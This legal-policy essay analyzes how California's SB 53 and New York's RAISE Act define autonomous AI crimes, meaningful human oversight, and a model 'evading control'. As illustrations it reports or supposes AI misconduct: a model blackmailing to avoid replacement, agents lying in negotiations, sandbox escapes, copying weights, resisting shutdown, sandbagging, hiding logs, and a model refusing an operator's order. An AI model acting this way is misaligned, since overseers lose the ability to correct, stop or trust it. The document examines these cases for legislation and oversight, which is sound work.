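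ARI preferred the stricter first version of RAISE. It also wanted any federal law to let an agency change the list of reportable incidents and act quickly in an emergency. But ARI was judging SB 53 as a possible national standard, and it accepted that California could probably amend its law when necessary. It did not criticize the harm threshold. Its brief therefore supports the complaint about developers' discretion more than the complaint about waiting for harm.

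Encode has also become more critical of the law's limits. In September 2025 its vice president of public policy, Adam Billen, praised SB 53 as the first legislation that would hold companies to their public safety promises. A year later its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent loss of control.

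### Leaving the subject to science or to Congress

Opponents of state legislation argue that loss of control is too poorly understood to put into a statute. They also argue that, even if it were well understood, Congress should deal with it rather than the states.

Eight members of Congress from California made an early version of the first argument in 2024, when they urged Newsom not to sign SB 1047 and, according to Mission Local, called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". A year later, the committee's staff conceded that experts disagreed considerably about how much danger rogue or deceptive AI posed, partly because there was little evidence, though it was growing. Calling the concerns hypothetical is harder to defend now. Ziosi and colleagues describe formerly hypothetical risks as "serious, documented concerns" and mention models that broke into outside databases.

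Lawmakers can accept that the danger is real and still doubt that they can define it. The staff's discussion of loss of control included an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but instead drove in circles and crashed into other boats because that scored more points. That system pursued a badly chosen goal, whereas Claude, in the blackmail test also cited by the staff, tried to stop people from replacing it. If "loss of control" covers both, a developer may reasonably be unsure what to look for.

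CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association raised this problem in a joint letter in September 2025, which the committee's analysis reprints. They objected that the bill's test for whistleblower reports, which refers to catastrophic risk, used "inherently subjective" terms. They wrote that researchers often try new things in new settings and may disagree about which actions create a risk. They wanted a clear line so that everyone would know when to report a developer's activities.

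They also worried that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident, and they thought a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation. This complaint is stronger when the definition is less certain, because a company could be fined for failing to report something it honestly did not think qualified.

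The same letter argued that the law should regulate models based on their risk, not the size of their developers. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. It also said the original developer should not be responsible for a model that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. These are arguments for a differently designed law, and the letter did not say that states should refrain from regulating AI.

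Khan (2026) makes a more technical version of the argument about definitions in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The paper analyzes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, not SB 53. Khan found no agreed method for evaluating either loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Researchers cannot define recursive self-improvement, Khan wrote, and an obligation to monitor it cannot bind anyone until they can measure it. Khan also doubted that a "critical safety incident" would be easy to define. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

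The problem is less severe for SB 53 than for a law that requires a specific test result, because a company can comply by describing its own method, even if other companies use different ones. But two companies could then mean different things by "evading control" in their reports, and the state would have no accepted measure for comparing those reports.

CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and OpenAI wanted national policy instead of the California bill. On the podcast with Wiener, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, gave a fuller argument for leaving the matter to Congress. He thought states could reasonably regulate data centers or the use of AI in hiring and housing, but that the way a company builds a frontier model affects people in Minnesota as much as people in California. California can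 regulate the leading developers largely because they happened to set up there, which he considered a poor reason for it to decide for the country.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, the podcast's other host, asked Wiener whether California was being consistent. It objects when other states try to apply their abortion laws beyond their borders, but some supporters of bills like SB 53 openly hope for nationwide effects. Wiener answered that imprisoning someone for helping a person get an abortion was very different from setting rules for companies that do business in California.

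Rozenshtein also raised a constitutional question that connects the two arguments. Under the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision, a government can require businesses to disclose "factual and uncontroversial" information. If experts disagree about whether models could escape human control, a company might argue that the state is forcing it to speak on a controversial subject. Rozenshtein suggested responding that SB 53 mostly makes companies report what they have already done, and lets them say they have done nothing. Wiener compared the disclosures to the filings companies make for investors.

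Wiener agreed that one good federal law would be better than 50 state laws, but he did not expect Congress to pass one soon. He noted that Congress had still not passed a general data privacy law and that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. He also feared that Congress might pass a weak law and use it to override stronger state ones. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can accept federal laws or guidance in place of the state's requirements if they are at least as strict. The act also overrides local regulation of frontier models, so California has accepted the case for uniform rules within its own borders.

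Khan's analysis does not support overriding the state laws now. Khan warned that if Congress overrode them before federal agencies had working evaluation methods, there might be a period with no functioning law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the federal government has nevertheless opposed state laws on frontier AI, even as several states have converged on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

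Some opponents have since changed their position. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Representative Ro Khanna, who signed the 2024 letter, still prefers federal regulation.

### What divides them

Much of the disagreement is about which behavior the autonomous-crime clause should identify. A short list of familiar crimes gives companies and officials something definite to look for. The oversight test separates what a model does on its own from what people do with it. Someone who wants early warnings may care more that a model acted without being asked than whether a human would have committed a crime by doing the same thing. CalChamber complains that ordinary software already acts with limited human intervention, which raises a separate doubt about whether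 any test of human involvement can distinguish dangerous autonomy from routine automation.

The evasion clause raises the question of who should define control. Under "trust but verify", developers can start with their own definitions and improve them as researchers learn more. ARI's criticism implies that a company could choose a definition its models will easily satisfy. For those who think the subject is not ready for legislation, letting companies choose does not help, because officials would still have no agreed standard for judging their definitions.

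The industry groups are closer to the law's defenders than to its other critics on how much harm must occur before a company has to report an incident, because they had asked for a narrower bill and largely got one. A high threshold limits reports to a small number of serious incidents and leaves smaller warning signs to the companies' own risk assessments. Those who want earlier reporting do not think these assessments can adequately replace telling the state when a model has actually escaped control, even if nobody was hurt.

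## Autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a person did it

The autonomous-crime clause covers unsupervised cyberattacks and the equivalents of murder, assault, extortion and theft. Both statutes define ordinary terms such as "affiliate" and "property", but neither AGORA's copy of SB 53 nor the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "oversight", "cyberattack" or any of the four crimes. A court can use the state's penal code to define the crimes, but it has little more than ordinary meaning to rely on for "oversight" and "cyberattack".

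### What counts as meaningful oversight

The clause applies if there was "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The natural reading is that all three must be missing, so any one of them keeps the model's conduct outside the clause. The words overlap, but oversight suggests watching, intervention suggests stepping in, and supervision suggests directing someone's work. "Meaningful" applies to all three, and courts generally avoid readings that leave a word with no effect, so a reviewer in name only should not be enough to keep the conduct outside the clause.

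Diplomats and philosophers have argued for years about a similar phrase, "meaningful human control", as it applies to autonomous weapons. Many think that a person who presses a button without knowing what will follow is not really in control. They ask whether the person understood what the system was about to do, had time to decide and could have stopped it. Those questions are also useful for interpreting the clause, although "oversight" is a weaker word than "control".

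Suppose an office worker must approve every action that a group of AI agents takes, and the agents send 600 requests an hour, leaving six seconds for each. The worker has formally authorized every action, including a transfer that empties a customer's account. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to accept what an automated system suggests and to stop looking for signs that it is wrong. A reviewer who found nothing wrong in the first 5,000 requests is likely to check the next one less closely.

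A court would ask what the worker could see, how often the worker refused requests, and what happened after a refusal. If the worker had been refusing 40 requests a day and knew how to recognize a suspicious transfer, the oversight was probably meaningful even though it failed this time. The oversight was probably not meaningful if the screen showed only a step number and an "approve" button.

Oversight by another AI model does not count, because the clause requires human oversight. If a second model reads the first one's logs but nobody reads the second one's warnings, the first model is legally unsupervised. The developer has a much better argument that there is human oversight if the second model reports a few suspicious actions a day to an engineer who can stop the work.

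Legislators could have been more specific. Another bill that the California State Assembly analyzed would require a person to monitor AI systems that state agencies use in critical infrastructure, and to approve "any plan or action" the systems propose, with some exceptions. The worker with six seconds per request might satisfy that rule, since the worker does approve the requests. The vaguer word "meaningful" lets a court consider how good the review was, but a developer can't be sure in advance what the court will decide.

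Suppose a business owner tells an agent to collect unpaid invoices and leaves for the weekend, and the agent breaks into a debtor's bank account. The clause probably applies, because setting a task is different from overseeing how the agent carries it out. The owner could argue that the instructions were a form of supervision. That argument is stronger if the instructions included a spending limit or a list of forbidden methods, and stronger still if the owner had approved a plan that mentioned the bank account.

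An agent's methods can be hard to predict from its instructions. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) had pairs of AI agents negotiate a software license in 100 sessions. They told one agent to keep the cost down and the other to maximize revenue, but gave neither a script. The agents regularly lied to each other, inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

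The business owner may still have to pay for what the agent did. Gervais and Nay argue that under agency law, which governs when one person is responsible for another's acts, someone who gives an agent a broad mandate usually bears the risk of how the agent uses it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) analyzes a bill that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Under such a rule, a company may be liable for damages even if nobody was supervising its model, whereas under SB 53 it can take an incident outside the clause by showing that somebody was.

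The clause does not apply when a thief decides each of a model's steps, because the thief is supervising it. The same is true of the criminal gang that directs every stage of an attack on a power grid. The text does not require the human supervisor to be honest or to work for the developer. A state attorney general could argue that oversight is "meaningful" only if its purpose is to prevent harm, but then the clause would cover most deliberate misuse as well as autonomous conduct.

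If the thief types "steal as much as you can" and then leaves the model unsupervised, the case resembles that of the business owner, and the clause probably applies. So the law may count the theft only if the thief didn't closely supervise the model, even though the victims lose the same amount either way. This makes sense only if the clause is meant to identify dangerous autonomy and leave ordinary computer crime to other laws.

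Many incidents will mix supervised and unsupervised work. The clause requires the "conduct" to be unsupervised, so a court would probably look at the particular acts that made up the crime. If an engineer watches an agent until midnight and it steals $2 billion at 3 a.m., the earlier supervision should not matter. If the engineer discovers the theft at 4 a.m. and shuts the agent down, that intervention comes after the crime is complete.

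### Cyberattacks

The words "if the conduct had been committed by a human" apply to the four crimes but not to cyberattacks. An unsupervised cyberattack therefore counts without the need to establish which crime a human would have committed, or with what intent.

The word "attack" raises part of that question again, because it usually implies a purpose. In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a server with requests until it stops working. An agent might accidentally do the same to a hospital's server while trying to download many records. The effect on the hospital would be identical, but few people would call the accident an attack.

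Other cases are uncertain because nobody has settled what counts as a cyberattack. An agent might log in to a company's system with a password it found in a public file, or a security-testing agent might access computers outside the set it was authorized to test. Liability under American computer-crime laws generally depends on whether someone had permission to use a system. If a court applied that test, both agents would probably have committed a cyberattack. If it instead defined a cyberattack as breaking in to steal or destroy something, gaining access would not be enough.

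The cyberattack wording may well matter more in practice than the list of crimes, because today's models act mostly through computers, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### The four crimes in two penal codes

SB 53 and the RAISE Act name the same crimes but don't specify which definitions apply. A California court would presumably use California's Penal Code, and a New York court would presumably use New York's Penal Law. The two codes differ enough that the same conduct could satisfy the clause in one state but not the other.

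| Crime | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | Unlawful killing with malice: intending to kill, or knowingly endangering life with conscious disregard | Intentional killing, reckless killing with depraved indifference to life, or causing a death during certain other felonies |
| Assault | Attempting to injure someone violently, with the present ability to do so | Causing physical injury intentionally, recklessly or, with a dangerous instrument, through criminal negligence |
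| Extortion | Obtaining property, something else of value or an official act through wrongful force or fear | Obtaining property through threats, as a form of larceny |
| Theft | Stealing, embezzling or obtaining property by fraud | Larceny: wrongfully taking, obtaining or withholding property with intent to deprive the owner or to appropriate it |

Justia's *CA Penal Code § 187* (2024) defines murder as an unlawful killing with "malice aforethought". In this legal sense, malice doesn't require hatred. Justia's *CA Penal Code § 188* (2024) divides it into express malice, a deliberate intention to take a life unlawfully, and implied malice, which the code describes with the phrase "an abandoned and malignant heart".

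In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the Supreme Court of California clarified that implied malice requires a defendant to know that their conduct endangers someone's life and to consciously disregard the danger. Two large dogs had killed a woman in the hallway of a San Francisco apartment building, after about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs. The Supreme Court rejected the tests that both lower courts had used. The trial judge thought that one of the owners, Marjorie Knoller, could be guilty of murder only if she knew that her conduct had a high probability of causing death. The Court of Appeal thought that knowing of a risk of serious injury was enough.

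New York's definition has no implied malice. Under the New York State Senate's *Murder in the second degree* (2024), the nearest equivalent is recklessly creating a grave risk of death, and causing a death, in circumstances that show "a depraved indifference to human life". Depraved indifference is hard to prove. The New York Appellate Digest's *Grossly Negligent and Reckless Driving Did Not Support Conviction* (2014) describes a case in which a driver killed a pedestrian during a police chase. The state's highest court found the driving grossly negligent and reckless, but not depravedly indifferent, because the driver had tried to avoid injuring people. If a model recognized that it was endangering lives, took a few precautions and carried on, its conduct might amount to murder in California but not in New York.

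The two states' assault laws differ more. California's definition, in Justia's *CA Penal Code § 240* (2024), dates from 1872 and covers an attempt to injure someone by a person with the "present ability" to do it, even if nobody is hurt. In *People v. Chance* (2008), the Supreme Court of California decided that a man could be guilty of assault even though his gun was pointing away from a police officer and had no bullet in the firing chamber. Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 120.00* (2014) requires an injury.

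That difference will rarely affect the outcome of a case under the clause, since most violent incidents that reach the harm threshold will injure people. It could matter if a model drove a fleet of trucks at a crowd, missed everyone and destroyed a billion dollars' worth of buildings. California could treat that as assault, but New York probably could not because nobody was injured.

The required state of mind is more important, and New York's definition is broader on this point. In *People v. Williams* (2001), the Supreme Court of California considered a man who fired a shotgun at a truck's wheel well while his rival was crouching nearby. The court held that assault requires an intentional act and actual knowledge of the facts that make physical force against another person likely, but not an intention to injure anyone. Recklessness or negligence is not enough. In New York, a person commits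 assault by injuring someone recklessly, or by injuring someone through criminal negligence with a weapon or other dangerous instrument. Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 15.05* (2014) defines criminal negligence as failing to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where that failure is a gross departure from reasonable care.

New York's legislature copied the terms "extortion" and "theft" into the RAISE Act, but they don't quite match the state's own penal law. Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 155.05* classes stealing, false pretenses and extortion as larceny, along with more specialized wrongs such as issuing bad checks, withholding wages and fraudulently obtaining the deed to a house. A court would have to decide whether "theft" in the RAISE Act means all of this or only what people ordinarily call theft.

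The two states also define extortion differently. New York requires the victim to hand over property, while section 518 of California's Penal Code also covers "other consideration" and the official acts of public officers. If a model threatened to expose a regulator's secret unless the regulator approved a merger, that could be extortion in California. In New York, it would more likely be coercion, a separate crime that is not on the list. Claude's blackmail in the test described above would probably not be extortion in New York either, because staying in operation is probably not property under the state's definition.

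### Crimes missing from the list

Goodwin summarizes the clause as covering "serious crimes", but most serious crimes are not on the list. The omissions include:

- manslaughter and other unintended killings;
- arson;
- kidnapping;
- sabotage and other deliberate damage to property;
- coercion;
- reckless endangerment.

Some of these crimes can still fall under the clause indirectly. Robbery is not named, but it includes theft. New York's murder statute lists arson and kidnapping among its felonies, so if a model deliberately burned down a building and someone died, the death could be murder even if the model had not intended to kill anyone. California also has a felony-murder rule but limits who can be convicted under it. Sabotage may count as a cyberattack if the model has to break into a computer system to carry it out.

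The clause probably doesn't cover some other disasters. Suppose a chemical company gives a model legitimate control of a plant, and the model deliberately ruins $1.5 billion worth of equipment without hurting anyone. The model didn't break in or take the equipment for itself or anyone else, so calling the damage a cyberattack or theft would be a stretch. The evasion clause might still apply. The result would be much the same if the model set a fire that destroyed an empty town.

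Gervais and Nay imagine a trading system that develops a strategy of deception or market manipulation that nobody asked for. Market manipulation is not on the list either. A state could try to describe it as theft by false pretenses, but that description fits better if the system lied to particular people and obtained their property as a result than if it moved prices and caused losses across a whole market.

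O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn that AI agents will become increasingly capable of acts that "would be illegal if performed by humans". Their wording is very close to the clause's, but they apply it to much more than four crimes, including torts (wrongs for which the victim can sue) and other breaches of the law. Their scope is wider because they are writing about how to design agents that obey the law in general.

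The most important omission is manslaughter. Open Casebook's *Involuntary Homicide Part I* reproduces New York's definition of second-degree manslaughter, which includes recklessly causing another person's death. The killer's state of mind distinguishes this crime from most murders, and it is unclear whether a model has a state of mind or how the clause deals with it.

### The missing state of mind

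Criminal law usually deals with dangerous things by judging the people responsible for them. The judges in *People v. Knoller* disagreed about what the dogs' owner had to know, but they did not have to decide whether the dogs acted with malice. The autonomous-crime clause instead focuses on the model itself.

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) asks whether a court should examine the person's state of mind or the model's, and by what criteria, when someone hands a decision to an AI system to avoid responsibility for it. The clause applies only when no human was meaningfully involved, so in most cases it rules out examining the person's state of mind. It provides no criteria for examining the model's.

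The penal codes don't help much either. New York's Penal Law defines "conduct" as an act or omission "and its accompanying mental state", and an "act" as a bodily movement, according to the New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of terms*. That definition covers only the Penal Law, and the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, so a court would almost certainly read "conduct" in the RAISE Act as ordinary behavior. If the Penal Law definition did apply, a model without a body could not engage in conduct, and the criminal part of the clause would never take effect.

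Under another, more useful New York rule, courts must assume that a crime requires a guilty state of mind unless the legislature clearly meant otherwise (Public.Law, *N.Y. Penal Law Section 15.15*, 2014). The RAISE Act does not create a crime, so the rule doesn't strictly apply to the clause, but it shows how much of a crime's definition a court would ignore if it looked only at the physical result.

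The phrase "if the conduct had been committed by a human" leaves at least three ways to deal with intent. A court could imagine a human who did what the model did and had the necessary intent. It could look for signs of intent in the model's behavior. Or it could ignore intent and look only at the act.

The clause would be very broad if we imagined a human with the intent that the crime requires. Almost any fatal act would be murder if we assumed the person meant to kill, and almost any mistaken payment would be theft if we assumed an intent to steal. The names of the crimes would then describe only the kind of damage a model did.

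Ignoring intent leads to nearly the same result. It is also a problem because, as *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) points out, intent can help define what makes an act wrong as well as how severely to punish it. Theft is the clearest case among the four crimes. Someone who takes a stranger's suitcase from an airport carousel by mistake does the same thing physically as a thief, but without the intent, they have not committed even a lesser kind of theft.

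Looking for signs of intent in the model's behavior is closest to what criminal courts already do. Gervais and Nay note that courts can't see into a human defendant's mind either, and usually infer intent from what the person did. They regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, one that courts also apply to corporations, which have no minds.

Gervais and Nay also tested whether AI agents behave in ways from which courts infer purpose. They asked an agent to set up a web server with a login system and obstructed it with missing software, file-permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it almost never repeated a failed command unchanged. It did best when it faced all four obstacles at once, because it then abandoned the broken tools and found another way to do the job. Gervais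 and Nay argue that courts would treat such persistence in a human defendant as evidence of purpose.

This was one harmless programming task, and persistence shows more about an agent's goal than about side effects. If an agent tries five ways of getting into a bank account, access to the account is probably one of its goals. But an agent that tries five ways of meeting a production target, the last of which releases a toxic gas, may have no goal that involves the people nearby. A court would need evidence that the model had recognized the danger to them to call the second case murder. That evidence might come from warnings the model overrode or from its written reasoning, though written reasoning is not always an accurate record of how a model reached a decision.

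Scholars disagree about whether a model can have a guilty state of mind. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) reviews several answers. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch tentatively suggest that an autonomous system might have one, in which case courts would need a definition of intent to apply to it. Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor discuss a shopping program that bought ecstasy tablets. They conclude that an AI system can carry out the physical part of a crime, and they think it can also have the necessary state of mind if it has beliefs and desires and plans how to satisfy those desires.

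Their account fits an older kind of AI, in which programmers represented beliefs and plans explicitly. Today's models learn statistical patterns from data, and it is harder to say which part of a model is a belief. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* describes a related difficulty with systems that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, without predicting the consequences of those actions. Their behavior resembles human habit, and someone might compare it to automatism, the legal term for behavior a person is not aware of. If the comparison holds, such systems may be unable to act intentionally. Modern agents that write out plans before they act look less like these systems.

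Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would avoid the question of whether an AI program has intent. They think current programs lack intentions in the human sense, and they worry that companies could escape liability by using programs wherever the law requires intent. They propose two remedies that the law already uses elsewhere. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or courts could hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, even where a human defendant would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely.

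Ayres and Balkin have a good reason for treating programs more strictly than people. The law often requires proof of a guilty mind to protect people's liberty and to avoid deterring innocent behavior. A program has no liberty to protect, and it will not censor itself for fear of prosecution.

The proposal is hard to apply to this clause because it mainly concerns making people and companies pay for harm, and its own examples are defamation and copyright. The clause determines which incidents count, and doesn't make anyone pay for them. Legislators defined those incidents by naming crimes. They left manslaughter off the list, which would have no effect if carelessness were enough to turn a killing into murder.

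Judging intent from behavior therefore seems to fit the wording best, because it gives effect to the phrase about a human and preserves the difference between murder and manslaughter. But the drafters removed earlier wording about states of mind, a model's victims suffer the same harm whatever its goals were, and California's courts must interpret SB 53 liberally. A judge who gave more weight to those points could adopt Ayres and Balkin's presumption and treat foreseeable harm as intended.

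Intent matters less when a developer is assessing catastrophic risk in advance than it does after an incident. In the assessment, the developer has to consider what a model might do, and it can assume that a model might deliberately kill people even if it doesn't know whether any model ever will. After an incident, the developer has to decide which crime, if any, a particular act resembled.

### Sixty deaths by mistake

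Suppose a chain of hospitals uses a frontier model to adjust patients' intravenous drugs overnight without human review. One night the model confuses milligrams with micrograms on a new label and sends the wrong dose to every pump that uses the drug. Sixty patients die. The model was doing its assigned task, had no sign that the dose was wrong and followed every instruction.

More than 50 people have died in what looks like a single incident, and the model had no meaningful human oversight. It did not attack a computer system, threaten anyone or take anything. Whether the clause applies therefore depends on whether the model's conduct would be murder or assault if a person had done it.

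A nurse who made the same mistake would probably not be guilty of murder in either state. Under California law, the nurse did not act with express malice, because the nurse did not intend to kill anyone. The nurse also did not act with implied malice under the test in *People v. Knoller*, because the nurse believed the dose was safe and so did not knowingly endanger anyone's life. In New York, the nurse did not intend to kill, showed no depraved indifference and was not committing another felony. If the mistake was bad enough, prosecutors might consider manslaughter or criminally negligent homicide, but neither is on the list.

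The answer changes if a court deals with intent differently:

| How the court treats intent | Are the deaths murder? |
|---|---|
| Looks for signs of it in the model's behavior | No |
| Presumes that the model intended foreseeable consequences, as Ayres and Balkin propose | Possibly, if the fatal overdose was foreseeable |
| Imagines a human who meant to kill the patients | Yes |
| Ignores it | Yes |

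The two states differ on assault. In California, the nurse would not be guilty, because *People v. Williams* requires actual knowledge of the facts that make injury likely, and the nurse was wrong about the most important one. In New York, causing physical injury through criminal negligence with a dangerous instrument is assault, and a lethal quantity of a drug could well qualify as a dangerous instrument. Prosecutors could argue that changing every patient's dose without checking the units was a gross departure from reasonable care. If a court agreed, the 60 deaths would fall within New York's clause as assaults, even though they were not murders.

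A New York court might reject that conclusion, because it would mean the RAISE Act covers negligent killings through a misdemeanor even though the legislature left out manslaughter. But New York's penal law calls such conduct assault, and the Act does not limit the word to serious or intentional assaults.

People could still face prosecution whatever the clause covers. Gervais and Nay argue that a person who releases a powerful system into a dangerous setting without adequate safeguards may be reckless, even if they didn't foresee exactly how it would cause harm. If hospital managers knew that the model sometimes confused units and let it run unsupervised anyway, prosecutors could consider charging them with manslaughter.

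The result for the model could also change if its log showed that it had identified the new dose as probably lethal, calculated that stopping to check would make it miss a deadline, and sent the dose anyway. A human who did that would have acted despite knowing that the act endangered life, which is implied malice in California. The same 60 deaths would then probably fall within California's clause as murder.

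## What counts as a model evading control

The hospital's model might still fall within the definition of catastrophic risk if it had evaded its developer's or user's control. On the facts so far, it probably had not. It stayed on the hospital's computers and did the job the hospital had given it, and any pharmacist who noticed the wrong dose could have switched it off. The case would be harder if the model had also silenced the alarm that would have alerted the pharmacist.

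The evasion clause is only nine words long: "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". "Evading" and "control" have no definition in either AGORA's copy of the California act or the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Some readers treat the clause as another name for loss of control. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an explainer on an internet forum, summarizes the three kinds of conduct as weapons help, autonomous crime and "loss of control". But both laws use that phrase elsewhere, and they have two more phrases for closely related ideas:

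- a catastrophic risk can involve a model "evading the control" of its developer or user;
- a critical safety incident can be a "loss of control" that causes death or injury;
- the deception clause covers a model that tries to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer;
- a frontier AI framework must cover models "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

Courts usually presume that different words in the same act have different meanings. The presumption is weaker here because the two phrases came from different sources, and the drafters may have adopted both without comparing them. The evasion clause came from the list of "dangerous capabilities" in the July 2025 version of SB 53, while "circumventing oversight mechanisms" came from Newsom's working group.

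"Control" could mean a person's overall power to direct and stop a model, or the particular measures that limit the model, such as a monitor, a password or a spending cap. The evasion clause uses the singular "control", which fits overall power better, while the deception clause uses the plural "controls", which refers to measures. Which meaning applies matters when a model defeats one safeguard but its developer could still turn it off.

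### Behavior that might qualify

The clearest case is a model that copies its weights to a computer its developer cannot access. The developer can no longer stop that copy, retrain it or see what it does, so the model has evaded control in either sense. A model that backs up its weights to the developer's servers because an engineer asked it to is still under control, so copying alone isn't enough.

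Resisting shutdown or retraining is nearly as clear a case. Suppose an engineer sends a stop command and the model rewrites a script so that it keeps running. If the engineer then cuts the power, the developer could argue that it never lost overall control of the model. But neither law sets a minimum duration for evading control, and a model running dangerous equipment could do a lot of damage in a few minutes. A model that objects to retraining but lets engineers retrain it has not evaded control. The blackmail in Anthropic's test is harder to classify, because Claude put pressure on a person who could decide its future but didn't disable anything.

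A model might also leave the computing environment that its developer set up for it. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to the internet. An agent that breaks out, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, has crossed a boundary that its developer set. But the model's weights may still be on the developer's own servers, where an engineer could switch it off, even while the agent sends commands to computers all over the world. If control means overall power, the developer still has it in principle, but that power is of little use if nobody at the company knows that the agent has left.

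It is less certain that a model evades control when it hides from monitors, for example by deleting its logs or deliberately doing badly on a test so that its developer underestimates it. The deception clause mentions "controls" and "monitoring" separately, which suggests that the drafters did not think of monitoring as a kind of control. But people cannot correct behavior they don't know about. A model that hides a forbidden action and then completes it has probably evaded control, though the argument is much weaker if it hides something harmless that its developer would have allowed.

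Ignoring instructions is the weakest candidate for evading control. A model that writes 700 words when a user asks for a 500-word summary has in some sense disobeyed, but nobody would say it had evaded control. If every departure from instructions counted, the clause would cover most mistakes models make, and the legislature would have had little reason to list any other conduct. An instruction to stop is different, because it is one of the main ways a user exercises control. An agent that keeps transferring money after its user has told it to stop comes much closer to the ordinary meaning of the clause.

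The wording therefore fits best when a model defeats a means people rely on to limit, redirect or stop it. That would cover a sandbox escape even if the developer could still have shut the model down. If a judge took "control" to mean overall power over the model, the clause would exclude many such escapes and cover little besides copied weights and prolonged resistance to shutdown.

### Purpose or malfunction

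"Evading" usually suggests a purpose. Tax lawyers, for example, distinguish evading tax from underpaying by mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes evasion as one of several "model behaviors", which implies that the model itself has to do something and that its developer's failure to control it is not enough.

But people also use the word "evade" where nobody has a purpose. Biologists say a virus evades the immune system, for example, when variants that happen to escape the body's defenses survive and spread. Something similar can happen when developers train a model by rewarding successful results. If switching off a monitor helps the model finish more tasks, training can reinforce that behavior whether or not the model has anything like an intention.

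California's legislature seems to have had accidents in mind too, since its findings mention malfunctions alongside malicious uses and give loss of control as an example. A model escaping its developer isn't usually malicious use, so a malfunction may be enough to count as evading control. In both laws, the evasion clause mentions no mental state and, unlike the autonomous-crime clause, doesn't refer to crimes that require one.

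Apollo Research tests AI models for deception. Its report *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes misalignment, where a model pursues something that people did not want, from "pure malfunctions". The two laws do not make this distinction. The report treats both as possible triggers for a loss of control, so if "evading" means the same as "loss of control", pure malfunctions would count under the clause too.

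An operator can lose control of a model without the model evading control. Suppose a frontier model runs a fleet of driverless trucks, and a faulty radio link loses the dispatcher's stop command, so the trucks drive on. The dispatcher has lost control, but it would be odd to say that the model evaded it, because the model never received the command. Suppose instead that the model has learned that stopping makes it miss delivery targets, and it disconnects the receiver. Here the model's own behavior defeats the dispatcher's control, though the deaths on the road might be the same in both cases.

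A court could separate the two without deciding whether a model can have intentions, by asking whether the model would have behaved differently without the control. The trucks in the first version would have kept driving with or without a receiver, but the model in the second version disconnected the receiver because it carried stop commands. Similarly, in the hospital example, a model that misreads a label sends the wrong dose whether or not an alarm is fitted, while a model that silences an alarm is responding to it. Engineers could sometimes check this by rerunning the model without the control, though the result wouldn't be conclusive, because models vary from run to run and some can tell when they are being tested.

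The broadest reading of loss of control comes from a lawsuit that four nonprofits filed in November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses "loss of control" for events in which models "acted without human intervention". Its examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent that bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

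The nonprofits are suing under a different law, so they did not need to follow SB 53's wording, but their description would be too broad as a reading of the evasion clause. The business owner who leaves an agent to collect invoices over a weekend has chosen to let it act without intervention. The agent evades control only if it breaks a limit that the owner or the developer has placed on it. The paywall case would therefore depend on what the agent's user and developer had allowed, not on what the website's owner wanted.

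### Whose control?

The clause refers to control by a "developer or user" but does not specify what happens when the two disagree. The Future of Privacy Forum's shorthand, "evading developer control", leaves out the user. In ordinary English, the clause's wording means that evading either one's control is enough. This reading is simple but gives odd results, because developers design models to disobey some users, and some users try to make models disobey their developers.

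The clause probably doesn't apply when a user removes a model's safeguards and has it write malicious software. The developer has lost control in one sense, because the model no longer follows the developer's rules. But the clause requires the model to do the evading, and here the user defeated the safeguards and the model is doing what the user wants. The clause is more likely to cover a model that drops its developer's restrictions without anyone asking, because that makes a task easier.

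A chatbot that refuses to tell a user how to make a poison because its developer told it to refuse is defying the user but obeying the developer. It makes more sense to say that the chatbot evaded neither party's control than that it evaded the user's, since the developer never gave users control over that behavior.

Because of the harm threshold, most refusals would have no legal significance, but some could. Suppose a model runs a dam under a developer's rule against any action it judges dangerous to people downstream. During a storm, it refuses the operator's order to open the gates, and the dam fails, killing 60 people. On a literal reading, the model evaded its user's control, even though it was following its developer's rule. The developer would reply that the operator had accepted a system with that limit. Much would depend on whether the operator knew about the rule and had another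 way to open the gates.

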